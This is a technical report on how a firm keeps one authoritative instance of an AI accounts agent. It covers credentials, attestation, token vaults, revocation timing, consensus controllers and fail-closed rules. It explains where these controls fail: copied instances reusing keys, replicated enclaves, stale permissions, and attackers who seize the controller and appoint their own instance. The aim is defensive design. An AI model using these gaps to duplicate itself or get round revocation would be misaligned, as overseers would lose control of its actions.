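Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it, because they can't sign a new request. This matters for agents because their tokens often pass through tool servers and other agents before reaching a service.

The protection disappears if somebody copies the whole instance. C, the copy, has B's private key, so it can sign new requests and the service will accept them. Refusing repeated signatures doesn't help, because B and C each produce new ones. DeltaBox's copies of a suspended process, for example, would all have the same key.

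The firm could keep the key in a chip that signs requests but never releases the key. A copy on another machine then can't sign anything. A copy on the same machine might still be able to, because a chip that signs for any program with the right permissions would sign for both B and C.

### Attestation of the running instance

With *attestation*, the issuer checks what is running before it issues a credential. SPIRE, a widely used program for identifying software services, checks properties of the requesting process, such as its user account, a fingerprint of its container image, and details of the cloud machine. An unrelated program on the same machine can't obtain B's credential just by requesting it.

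However, an exact copy may pass because it has the same image and may run under the same account. If the operator registered only those two properties, SPIRE would issue C a valid credential of its own. If the registered properties include a particular machine, SPIRE should refuse a copy running on another one.

Hardware attestation provides stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program inside an *enclave*, a protected area that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. The processor signs a statement identifying the code running there. Someone who copies B's disk doesn't get the enclave's memory or any key that exists only inside it.

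But Otsuka and colleagues warn that people can replicate enclaves across machines. The signed statement identifies the code, so a second enclave running the same code produces an equally valid statement. They consider detecting such replicas an open research problem. A firm that knows which instance it wants can avoid much of this problem if each enclave generates its own key when it starts and the controller registers only the chosen instance's key. C's enclave would have a different key, so the controller would refuse it even though its attestation is valid. But if an enclave saves its key to disk so that it can restart, a second enclave with the same code on the same machine might be able to load that key.

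Attestation also can't establish whether an instance is current. If A freezes and B takes over, A is still running approved code on approved hardware when it resumes, so the firm must also revoke A's key or check its epoch.

### A separate service that holds the secret

The firm can instead keep the bank token away from the agent. A *token vault* stores the token and gives the agent a handle, a reference the bank does not recognize. The agent sends its request and the handle to the vault, and the vault calls the bank. Some vaults instead give the agent a short-lived token for a single call, and a copy of the agent may then contain that token too.

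*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole identity. It puts a trusted program, the kernel, between the agent and its models, tools and storage.

1. The kernel generates the agent's private key and keeps it.
2. A remote registry signs an identity card that links the key to the developer, the code, the operator and the place where the agent runs.
3. The agent asks the kernel to sign something, using a handle instead of the key.
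4. The kernel checks each tool call against the agent's permissions before letting it through.

If somebody copies only the agent's process, C gets the handle but not the key. Whether C can use the handle depends on how the kernel recognises its caller. In AgentKernel, each concurrent task gets its own short-lived token, which the kernel ties to one group of processes, so a copy outside that group should fail.

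Copying the whole machine is more serious because the copy includes the kernel. AgentKernel can store the key in an ordinary file, the operating system's password store, or an enclave. The copied machine would contain a key stored in a file and could sign as B, but it wouldn't contain a key that exists only in an enclave. A vault on a different machine avoids this problem because a snapshot of B's machine doesn't include it, but the snapshot may still include B's handle.

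If a separate service holds the bank token, the firm can cut off A without changing anything at the bank, a big practical advantage over the other remedies. The firm cancels A's handle, and A's next call fails. B isn't affected because it uses a different handle for the same token.

The firm should also issue B's identity itself, rather than let A create B as a sub-agent. In AgentKernel, a sub-agent's identity can't outlast its parent's, and revoking the parent also revokes every agent below it. This is useful if A has started helpers that the firm has forgotten about, but if A had created B, revoking A would shut out its own replacement.

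Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if the agent keeps its own credentials or has another route to its tools. Whoever deploys the system must prevent this. A firm that adds a vault to an existing assistant should therefore replace the old bank token, since copies may survive in backups and logs. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could also forge identities for any agent. The design's guarantees rest on written arguments that the researchers haven't yet checked with formal proofs.

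### Revocation while an action is under way

Even a service that checks every request with the issuer can act on a revoked permission. If a payment service confirms A's permission at 10:00:00 and the firm revokes it at 10:00:01, the service may still pay at 10:00:02 because the permission was valid when it checked.

Santos-Grueiro argues that the service must check permission in the same indivisible step as the change, as a tool does when it compares epochs. This is simple if one database stores both the permission and the change. Usually one organisation stores the permission and another makes the change, so no single database can establish whether a revocation or a change came first.

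To test this case, Santos-Grueiro built one service that stored approvals and another that updated support tickets. Five models prepared a total of 300 updates. Each combination of method and timing had the same result in all 15 of its runs.

| What the system checked | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Only that the ticket hadn't changed | Update went through | Update went through |
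| The approval, shortly before the update | Update stopped | Update went through |
| A single-use reservation, as part of the update | Update stopped | Update stopped |

A *reservation* is a short-lived permission for one exact change.

1. The approval service confirms that the approval is still in force.
2. It issues a reservation that names the change, the version of the ticket, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
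3. The ticket service checks the reservation, marks the number as used and updates the ticket, all in one transaction.

An update can still go through if the firm withdraws its approval between the second and third steps, because the reservation stays valid until it expires. The 300 runs did not test this case, because every withdrawal came before the second step, when the approval service could still refuse to issue the reservation. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the update can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. For a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 0.01 seconds, the limit is 1.02 seconds. To revoke approval immediately, the firm would need reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a transaction that covers both services.

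Very short reservations can expire before anyone uses them. In one test with 16 workers sharing a single program, almost no update finished within 100 milliseconds, because the program typically took 342 milliseconds to pass on a reservation. When each worker had its own program, over 95% of updates to separate tickets finished within 100 milliseconds, and nearly all finished within 300. So two nearby services can keep the gap under a second. A distant bank would probably need a longer gap, and it would also have to support reservations.

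Revoking one permission may not stop an instance that has others. Santos-Grueiro had agents fix software bugs and publish the results, and withdrew permission to publish after the agents had read that they had it. With the three strongest models, a service that didn't check the permission published all 12 results. A service that did check published none, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent published to a test site instead. This was the right behaviour, because the agent had separate permission to use the test site and its instructions named it as a fallback. But to shut A out completely, the firm has to revoke all of A's access, including to email and files.

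### What the identity record should contain

To revoke everything A holds, the firm needs a list of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes what a useful identity record should contain. The entries on the right are examples for B.

| Item in the record | Entry for B |
| :- | :- |
| Agent instance | B, started on 5 October at 10:00 |
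| Operator | The accounts firm |
| Person or process that authorised it | The firm's owner |
| Available tools | Email, the memory file and the payment proxy |
| Delegated scope | Paying approved invoices of up to €500 |
| Period of validity | Until 18:00 the same day |
| Evidence for reconstructing its actions | A log of its requests and the decisions on them |

The first item is essential here. If the record named only the assistant, the firm could revoke the assistant's access but not A's alone.

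Surapani and colleagues also recommend separating the credential an instance uses to identify itself at startup from its permission to act. C may have B's startup credential, but a person or policy would still have to approve its permission to pay. This separation only helps if the approval process consults the record, because a process that approves anything with a valid startup credential would also approve C.

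They propose four states for an identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension suits a silent instance, since the firm can reverse it if A turns out to be healthy and no other instance has replaced it. Retirement keeps the record, so an investigator can still find out what A did. Their list of reasons to revoke an identity includes a finished task, a leaked credential and a change of model. It should also include another instance taking over A's work.

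The record should also tie the epoch to the instance. An epoch is only a number, so A could read the current one in the shared memory file and attach it to its own request. A tool that checked the token and the epoch separately would accept both, even though they belonged to different instances. Santos-Grueiro calls this kind of error evidence pooling, and requires all the evidence for an action to belong to the same approval. In a test built to show the problem, a system with this rule refused mixed evidence from two approvals, and the same system without the rule accepted it. The issuer could prevent the error by writing the epoch into the token it signs for B, although an exact copy of B would still have that token.

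If every instance has its own credential, something else has to mark them as the same agent. *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates an actor's lasting identity from its credentials, login sessions and running instance. The firm can then revoke A's credential and issue one to B while the assistant keeps its identity and history.

Wang and colleagues distinguish an actor's identity from a service's reliance on its earlier login. Revoking a credential doesn't change who the actor is, but it may well change whether the service can still rely on that login. A system that confused the two could lose the assistant's history whenever it changed a key, or keep trusting instance A after its credential was revoked because the assistant was still a customer in good standing. A lasting identity doesn't limit how many instances can use it, however, so logs must name the instance as well as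 the assistant. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether A or B made a payment.

The published version of SoulAuth implements only part of this design. It passed 604 tests but failed nine further checks of whether the software follows the design. AI actors can already change keys without becoming new actors. But some older audit entries refer to a human user's account instead of the lasting identity, which would make it harder to trace what an agent had done.

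### Whether standards require an identifier for each instance

No adopted standard appears to require a separate identifier for every running instance of an agent, although a draft now defines one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. It lists five areas of work, including authentication and a reliable record of who did what. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April, it had no guidance on implementation, so it didn't explain how to identify an instance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also began a separate initiative on agent standards in February.

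The OpenID Foundation's work deals mainly with delegation and revocation. Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens that name both the user and the agent acting for them, so that a service can tell the two apart. Another foundation standard lets an agent request approval on a person's phone long after they have closed the browser. Neither requires the token to identify which of several instances is acting.

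The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has made more progress. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends ways to apply existing standards to agents. By September 2026 the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted this draft and continued it under a new name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change. The July version was intended as an informational document, which doesn't set a standard.

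*The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, an article by SecureW2, which sells certificate services, reports that the March version required each agent to have exactly one identifier and called fixed API keys an "antipattern", a common practice that developers should avoid. The article doesn't explain whether two instances of one agent need different identifiers. This matters because one agent configuration can run as thousands of instances at once, as Otsuka and colleagues note. If "agent" means the accounts assistant as a whole, A and B could share an identifier and still follow the rule.

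Platforms commonly run many agents under one client identifier in OAuth, the most widely used system for giving software limited access to an account. A separate draft from July, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), defines an identifier for each instance. A trusted component called an attester vouches for that identifier, and the issuer includes it in the instance's tokens. A bank that read the identifier could refuse A and accept B, even though both came from the same platform. The draft is an independent author's proposal, so no bank has to support it. It would expose an exact copy of B only if the attester could tell the two apart.

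## What a single controller costs when it fails

Most of the remedies so far send every instance through one service, which may grant leases, compare epochs, record the head or hold the bank token. The main objection is that if this service goes down, every agent that needs its permission stops, and if somebody breaks into it or misconfigures it, every agent is exposed. Amazon Web Services makes the first point in its Agentic AI Lens, a collection of design advice, where *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* says that a control plane (roughly, a controller) that fails "takes every agent with it".

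A controller that works 99.9% of the time is down for 8.76 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the accounts assistant also needs a payment proxy and a token vault, each with the same availability and independent faults, all three services work at once about 99.7% of the time, so the assistant is unavailable for about 26 hours a year.

The length of each outage matters as much as the total. With a 30-second lease renewed every 10 seconds, an owner that needs the controller only for renewals can work through a 15-second interruption, but a one-minute outage stops it. The same 8.76 hours of downtime could be about 2,100 interruptions of 15 seconds, which stop no working owner, or 525 outages of one minute, each of which stops them all.

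### One controller on several machines

A controller can run on several machines. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, a method that lets several servers keep identical copies of a log and act as one. One server leads and the rest follow. With five servers, the assistant would pass to B as follows.

1. B asks the leader for ownership.
2. The leader writes "B owns the assistant, epoch 8" in its log and sends this entry to the other four servers.
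3. Once two of them have stored it, three of the five servers have a copy. The entry is now committed, so no later leader can lose it.
4. The leader confirms to B that it is the owner.

If the leader stops sending messages, another server stands for election under a new term, a number that works like an epoch. Each server can vote only once per term and a candidate needs three votes, so a term can't have two leaders. A server also won't vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. Any three voters include at least one of the three servers that stored B's entry, so the next leader will have it too.

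If the network splits, with three servers on one side and two on the other, the three can elect a leader and commit entries. The two can do neither, even if one of them is the old leader, because both require three servers. The documentation for etcd, a widely used data store that runs on Raft, explains in *Understand failures* that a leader on the smaller side steps down. An instance that can reach only those two servers has lost its controller, even though both servers are healthy.

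A majority of n servers is ⌊n/2⌋ + 1. The last column of the table shows how long a majority would be unavailable each year if each server were down 1% of the time and servers failed independently.

| Servers | Majority | Failures tolerated | Time without a majority |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 88 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 174 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5.2 hours |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 minutes |

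Two servers are less reliable than one because both have to be working. etcd's documentation recommends an odd number of servers, since four can't survive any more failures than three.

Five minutes is optimistic, because real servers often share a power supply, a software bug or an administrator. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a controller for business agents that keeps its records in etcd. In tests, 6,560 competing attempts to claim 82 single-use permissions produced exactly one success for each permission. This is good evidence about how the controller handles competing requests, but it doesn't show how the controller would handle the loss of a machine, because all three etcd servers ran on the same host and a fault there would have stopped all of them.

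Even a well-spread group can't accept changes during an election, and if it permanently loses three of its five servers, an operator has to rebuild the group. After an election, etcd extends all leases so that none expires just because the servers were unavailable. This stops B from taking over too early, but it extends A's own deadline only if A has renewed its lease.

### Why two machines can't choose an owner

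Suppose the firm has only two machines, X and Y, and wants the assistant to survive the loss of either. Each machine then needs a rule to take over if the other goes silent. If Y fails, X takes over as intended. If only the link between them breaks, X receives nothing from Y, just as it would if Y had failed, so it takes over. Y does the same, and both machines now act as the assistant's owner.

The firm could decide in advance that X always has control. Y would then have to stop whenever it lost contact with X. This is safe, but the assistant also stops when X fails, so the second machine protects the data without keeping the assistant running. A longer timeout would only postpone the problem. A third machine helps, since X or Y can then form a majority with it. A person who can switch off one of the two machines could also settle which one takes control, but more slowly.

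### What the theorem of 2002 rules out

In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), Gilbert and Lynch proved a more general limit that the computer scientist Eric Brewer had proposed two years earlier. It applies to stored values that several machines can read and write.

- **Consistency.** All operations fit into a single order, as if each happened at one instant. A read that starts after a write has finished returns the written value or a later one.
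- **Availability.** Every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets a response.

By the theorem, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability if the network may lose messages. Suppose the link between two halves of a controller breaks, and the firm's owner then revokes a payment permission on one side. Availability requires the revocation to finish. A then asks the other side whether the permission is valid. That side must answer, and it has received the same messages as if nothing had been revoked, so it confirms the permission, which violates consistency.

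Gilbert and Lynch prove that the limit remains even if every machine has a clock and every delivered message arrives within a known time. Clocks do help while the network is delivering messages, because a machine can query a central server, wait for the longest possible round trip, and use an older value only if no reply comes.

For agents, this theorem implies that no controller can promise everyone a current answer during a split. For each kind of request, the firm has to choose between no answer and one that may be out of date. The theorem doesn't prove that firms should give up on single control, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to. It restricts a system only when messages may go missing, and it defines availability strictly. A five-server controller fails that definition when a split separates three servers from the other two, because those two still work but can't answer.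 The same controller could still serve nearly all requests over a year. The theorem also doesn't cover a bank payment, because the payment isn't a value in the controller's storage.

Some requests don't require this choice. Attiya, Enea and Román-Calvo (2025) prove in *Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)* that a storage system can answer immediately on every machine if and only if its rules never require one agreed order among simultaneous operations. Adding a note to a growing list doesn't require an agreed order, but taking the next invoice number from a shared counter does, because two instances that can't communicate would both take the same number.

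### What an agent can do without the controller

The strictest policy is to refuse every action when the controller fails. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a controller that must approve agents' actions, and a crash, timeout or broken connection never counts as approval. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which deals with robots controlled by language models, also refuses ordinary actions when its checks fail, but it allows a few pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force and calling for human help. An accounts assistant could likewise keep permission to alert the firm's owner.

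Most office work falls between an emergency stop and a payment, so the firm needs a rule for each type of action.

| Action | Cost of stopping | Risk of continuing | Sensible rule |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reading memory | Nobody can look up a supplier's terms | The terms may have changed | Use a local copy and show its age |
| Drafting | Staff wait for work that has no outside effect | The draft may need rewriting | Continue, and check the facts before using the draft |
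| Writing local notes | The firm may lose what the agent learned | The notes may contradict another instance's | Write to a separate file and merge it later |
| Sending a message | A supplier waits for a reply | Nobody can take back a promise or a leaked detail | Hold it, unless it is a routine acknowledgement approved in advance |
| Paying an invoice | The payment may be late | The firm may pay twice, or pay something it has since forbidden | Hold it, and let a person pay if it is urgent |

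For the last two rows, the firm can compare expected costs. If an action has probability p of being wrong and would then cost H, continuing makes sense only when pH is less than the cost of waiting. With a 2% risk of error on a €500 payment, the expected loss is at most €10. Paying therefore has the lower expected cost if a €40 late fee applies at midnight, but the assistant should wait if the invoice is due next week, because waiting then costs nothing.

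But the firm can't estimate p from ordinary days. When A loses contact with the controller, the controller may be down for everyone and unable to appoint a replacement, or A alone may have lost its connection and B may already be at work. A can't tell which has happened, and a duplicate payment is most likely in the second case. If the bank accepts an idempotency key based on the invoice number, the duplicate is no longer a concern, but the owner may still have withdrawn approval for the payment.

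For a complete failure, AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written manual procedures that staff have rehearsed. An employee could pay the urgent invoice on the bank's website. The employee is then in effect another instance, and has to record the payment where the assistant will check before it resumes, or the assistant may pay the invoice again.

### Where AWS's advice differs from strict control

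AWS recommends loose coupling, which means agents should finish the tasks they have started if the controller is briefly unavailable. AWS also recommends that the controller reassign a task when an agent stops sending signals. Each recommendation is reasonable, but together they can cause split-brain. If agent A loses its connection while paying a batch of invoices, it finishes the batch while the controller gives the same batch to agent B.

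The two recommendations are compatible if the firm limits how long an agent may continue alone and makes the controller wait longer than that before reassigning the task. This is a lease, and it has the usual weakness that A may freeze after its last check, then resume and act after the task has been reassigned. The advice is safest for tasks that are harmless to repeat.

AWS also wants agents to keep working when their memory store fails. Its *AGENTREL03-BP02 Architect fault-tolerant memory stores with redundancy and failover* suggests keeping a temporary copy of short-term memory inside the running program, and stored copies of frequently used items from long-term memory. An agent can answer a question about a supplier's terms from these copies. Under strict single control, however, it couldn't rely on them to make a payment, because they might contain old bank details or a permission the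 owner has revoked.

An arbiter is an agent that settles disputes between other agents. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* advises developers to call the arbiter only for conflicts, because sending every interaction through it would create a bottleneck. The arbiter ranks requests by priority when agents compete for a resource, compares confidence scores when their decisions conflict, and orders the rollback of changes that break a rule. It refers disputes it can't settle to a person.

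A strict controller gives permission before an action, but this arbiter acts only after an agent asks for help. If A and B are both about to pay invoice 114, neither has detected a conflict, so neither will ask. A rollback instruction afterwards won't return the money. The pattern suits the team of specialised agents AWS designed it for, and it would work for two instances that disagree about a supplier's terms, but it is a poor fit for accidental copies of one agent.

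### How often guards refuse harmless actions

Strict refusal can block safe actions even while the controller is working, because a change since the agent last read the data may have nothing to do with its action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They defined 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting access, and changed the data just before each one took effect. They paired changes that made the action unsafe with changes that didn't.

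For example, an agent wants to release a saved dataset that has passed validation and whose record is at version 17. If validation then fails, the record moves to version 18 and the release becomes unsafe. Updating only an audit field also moves the record to version 18, but the release is still safe. Adding a note elsewhere leaves the record at version 17.

Zheng and colleagues compared three guards on a real database. The first row of the table describes what they call a global epoch, which increases with every change to the data, not just when the owner changes.

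| What the guard checks | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely, of all decisions | Unforeseen hazards missed, of 5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Whether any data has changed | 100% | 29.0% | 2 |
| Whether the record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% | 2 |
| Whether the facts the action depends on still hold | 0% | 74.4% | 5 |

Apart from the hazards in the last column, none of the three guards allowed an unsafe write in the 3,520 scripted decisions each faced. With no guard, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. The version guard blocks any change to the record and allows the notes stored elsewhere, so the 80% depends on how the researchers built the test and doesn't estimate how often a deployed guard would be wrong. In a separate test with 16 programs changing data at random times, the version guard's unnecessary blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of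 harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%.

The last column is the best reason for keeping some broad checks. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that weren't on the list of facts, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The guard that checked only listed facts let all five through every time. The broader guards stopped three, because those happened to alter the record, but missed the other two, which involved data stored elsewhere.

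The test also suggests that the software around a model should record the version number itself. When the version guard relied on the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its requests. When the software recorded the number, there were no unsafe writes. The models placed 87% of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence bands, and their scores barely separated safe actions from unsafe ones. An arbiter that compares confidence scores would have little basis for choosing between proposals here, since a model can't lower its confidence in response to a change it hasn't seen.

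Agents retried blocked actions less often when they received more information with the refusal. After a justified block, they retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time if they learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the data. This fell to 26.6% when they received the current data, and to 1.6% when they also learned which condition had failed.

The accounts assistant's payment should go through if somebody has only corrected the spelling of a supplier's address, but it should stop if the bank details, the approval or the invoice's status has changed. The Continuity Kernel would reject the proposed payment in both cases because it compares whole versions. But this evidence doesn't justify acting during an outage, because every guard in the test could read the current data, and an agent without its controller usually can't. The models were also small,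 and the researchers wrote both the guards and the checker for the same 16 operations.

### When the controller gives the wrong permission

Refusing requests whenever the controller does not respond gives no protection against a controller that is running but approves the wrong things. Adding servers does not help either. Ongaro and Ousterhout's algorithm guarantees correct results only if servers fail by stopping, not if they send false messages. Suppose an administrator types an extra zero and sets the assistant's payment limit to €5,000 instead of €500. The leader records the change, the other four servers copy it, and all five would then agree to approve a €3,000 payment that the intended limit would have blocked.

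He and Yu demonstrated this by giving their controller a deliberately permissive policy. The controller authorised a harmful action even though its signatures, single-use permissions and other checks all worked. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls the component that issues permissions could authorise harmful actions too. Such an attacker could also appoint their own instance under epoch 9. Because fencing protects whichever instance the controller has named, every tool that compares epochs would then refuse B.

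The firm can use Byzantine agreement, a stricter kind of voting that works even when a limited number of servers send false information. Ding and colleagues note that shared agent state needs this protection when some participants may be hostile. It typically takes at least four servers to tolerate one that sends false information, compared with three to tolerate one that crashes. Byzantine agreement doesn't help if all the servers share the same wrong limit, or if one stolen administrator password gives access to all of them.

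Bad settings need other precautions. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* advises organisations to keep settings in one versioned place, check their format, introduce changes gradually and reverse them automatically if something goes wrong. Keeping settings in one place makes a mistake easier to find and correct, but without the other precautions it also sends the mistake to every agent at once. A format check would accept €5,000 as well as €500. Introducing the change gradually would help only if a person or an alarm recognised the first few large payments as wrong. Requiring a second person to approve any increase in the limit would catch the error more directly.

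The firm can also limit how much depends on each controller by dividing its agents among several, as long as each agent has only one. If it split 1,000 agents evenly among ten independent controllers, a break-in or a wrong setting at one would expose 100 agents instead of all 1,000. The average agent would lose as many hours to outages as before, but one controller's failure would no longer stop every agent.

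Separate controllers can't enforce a rule that covers all of them. He and Yu give the example of a service with three machines, at least two of which must stay up. Two agents each get permission to take a different machine out of service. Each permission is reasonable alone, but if both act, only one machine is left. To prevent this, the two permissions would have to draw on a shared reservation, which KedgeFlow doesn't yet provide. The accounts firm can protect its money more simply, by asking the bank to cap the assistant's daily payments and denying the controller's administrators the login that changes the cap.
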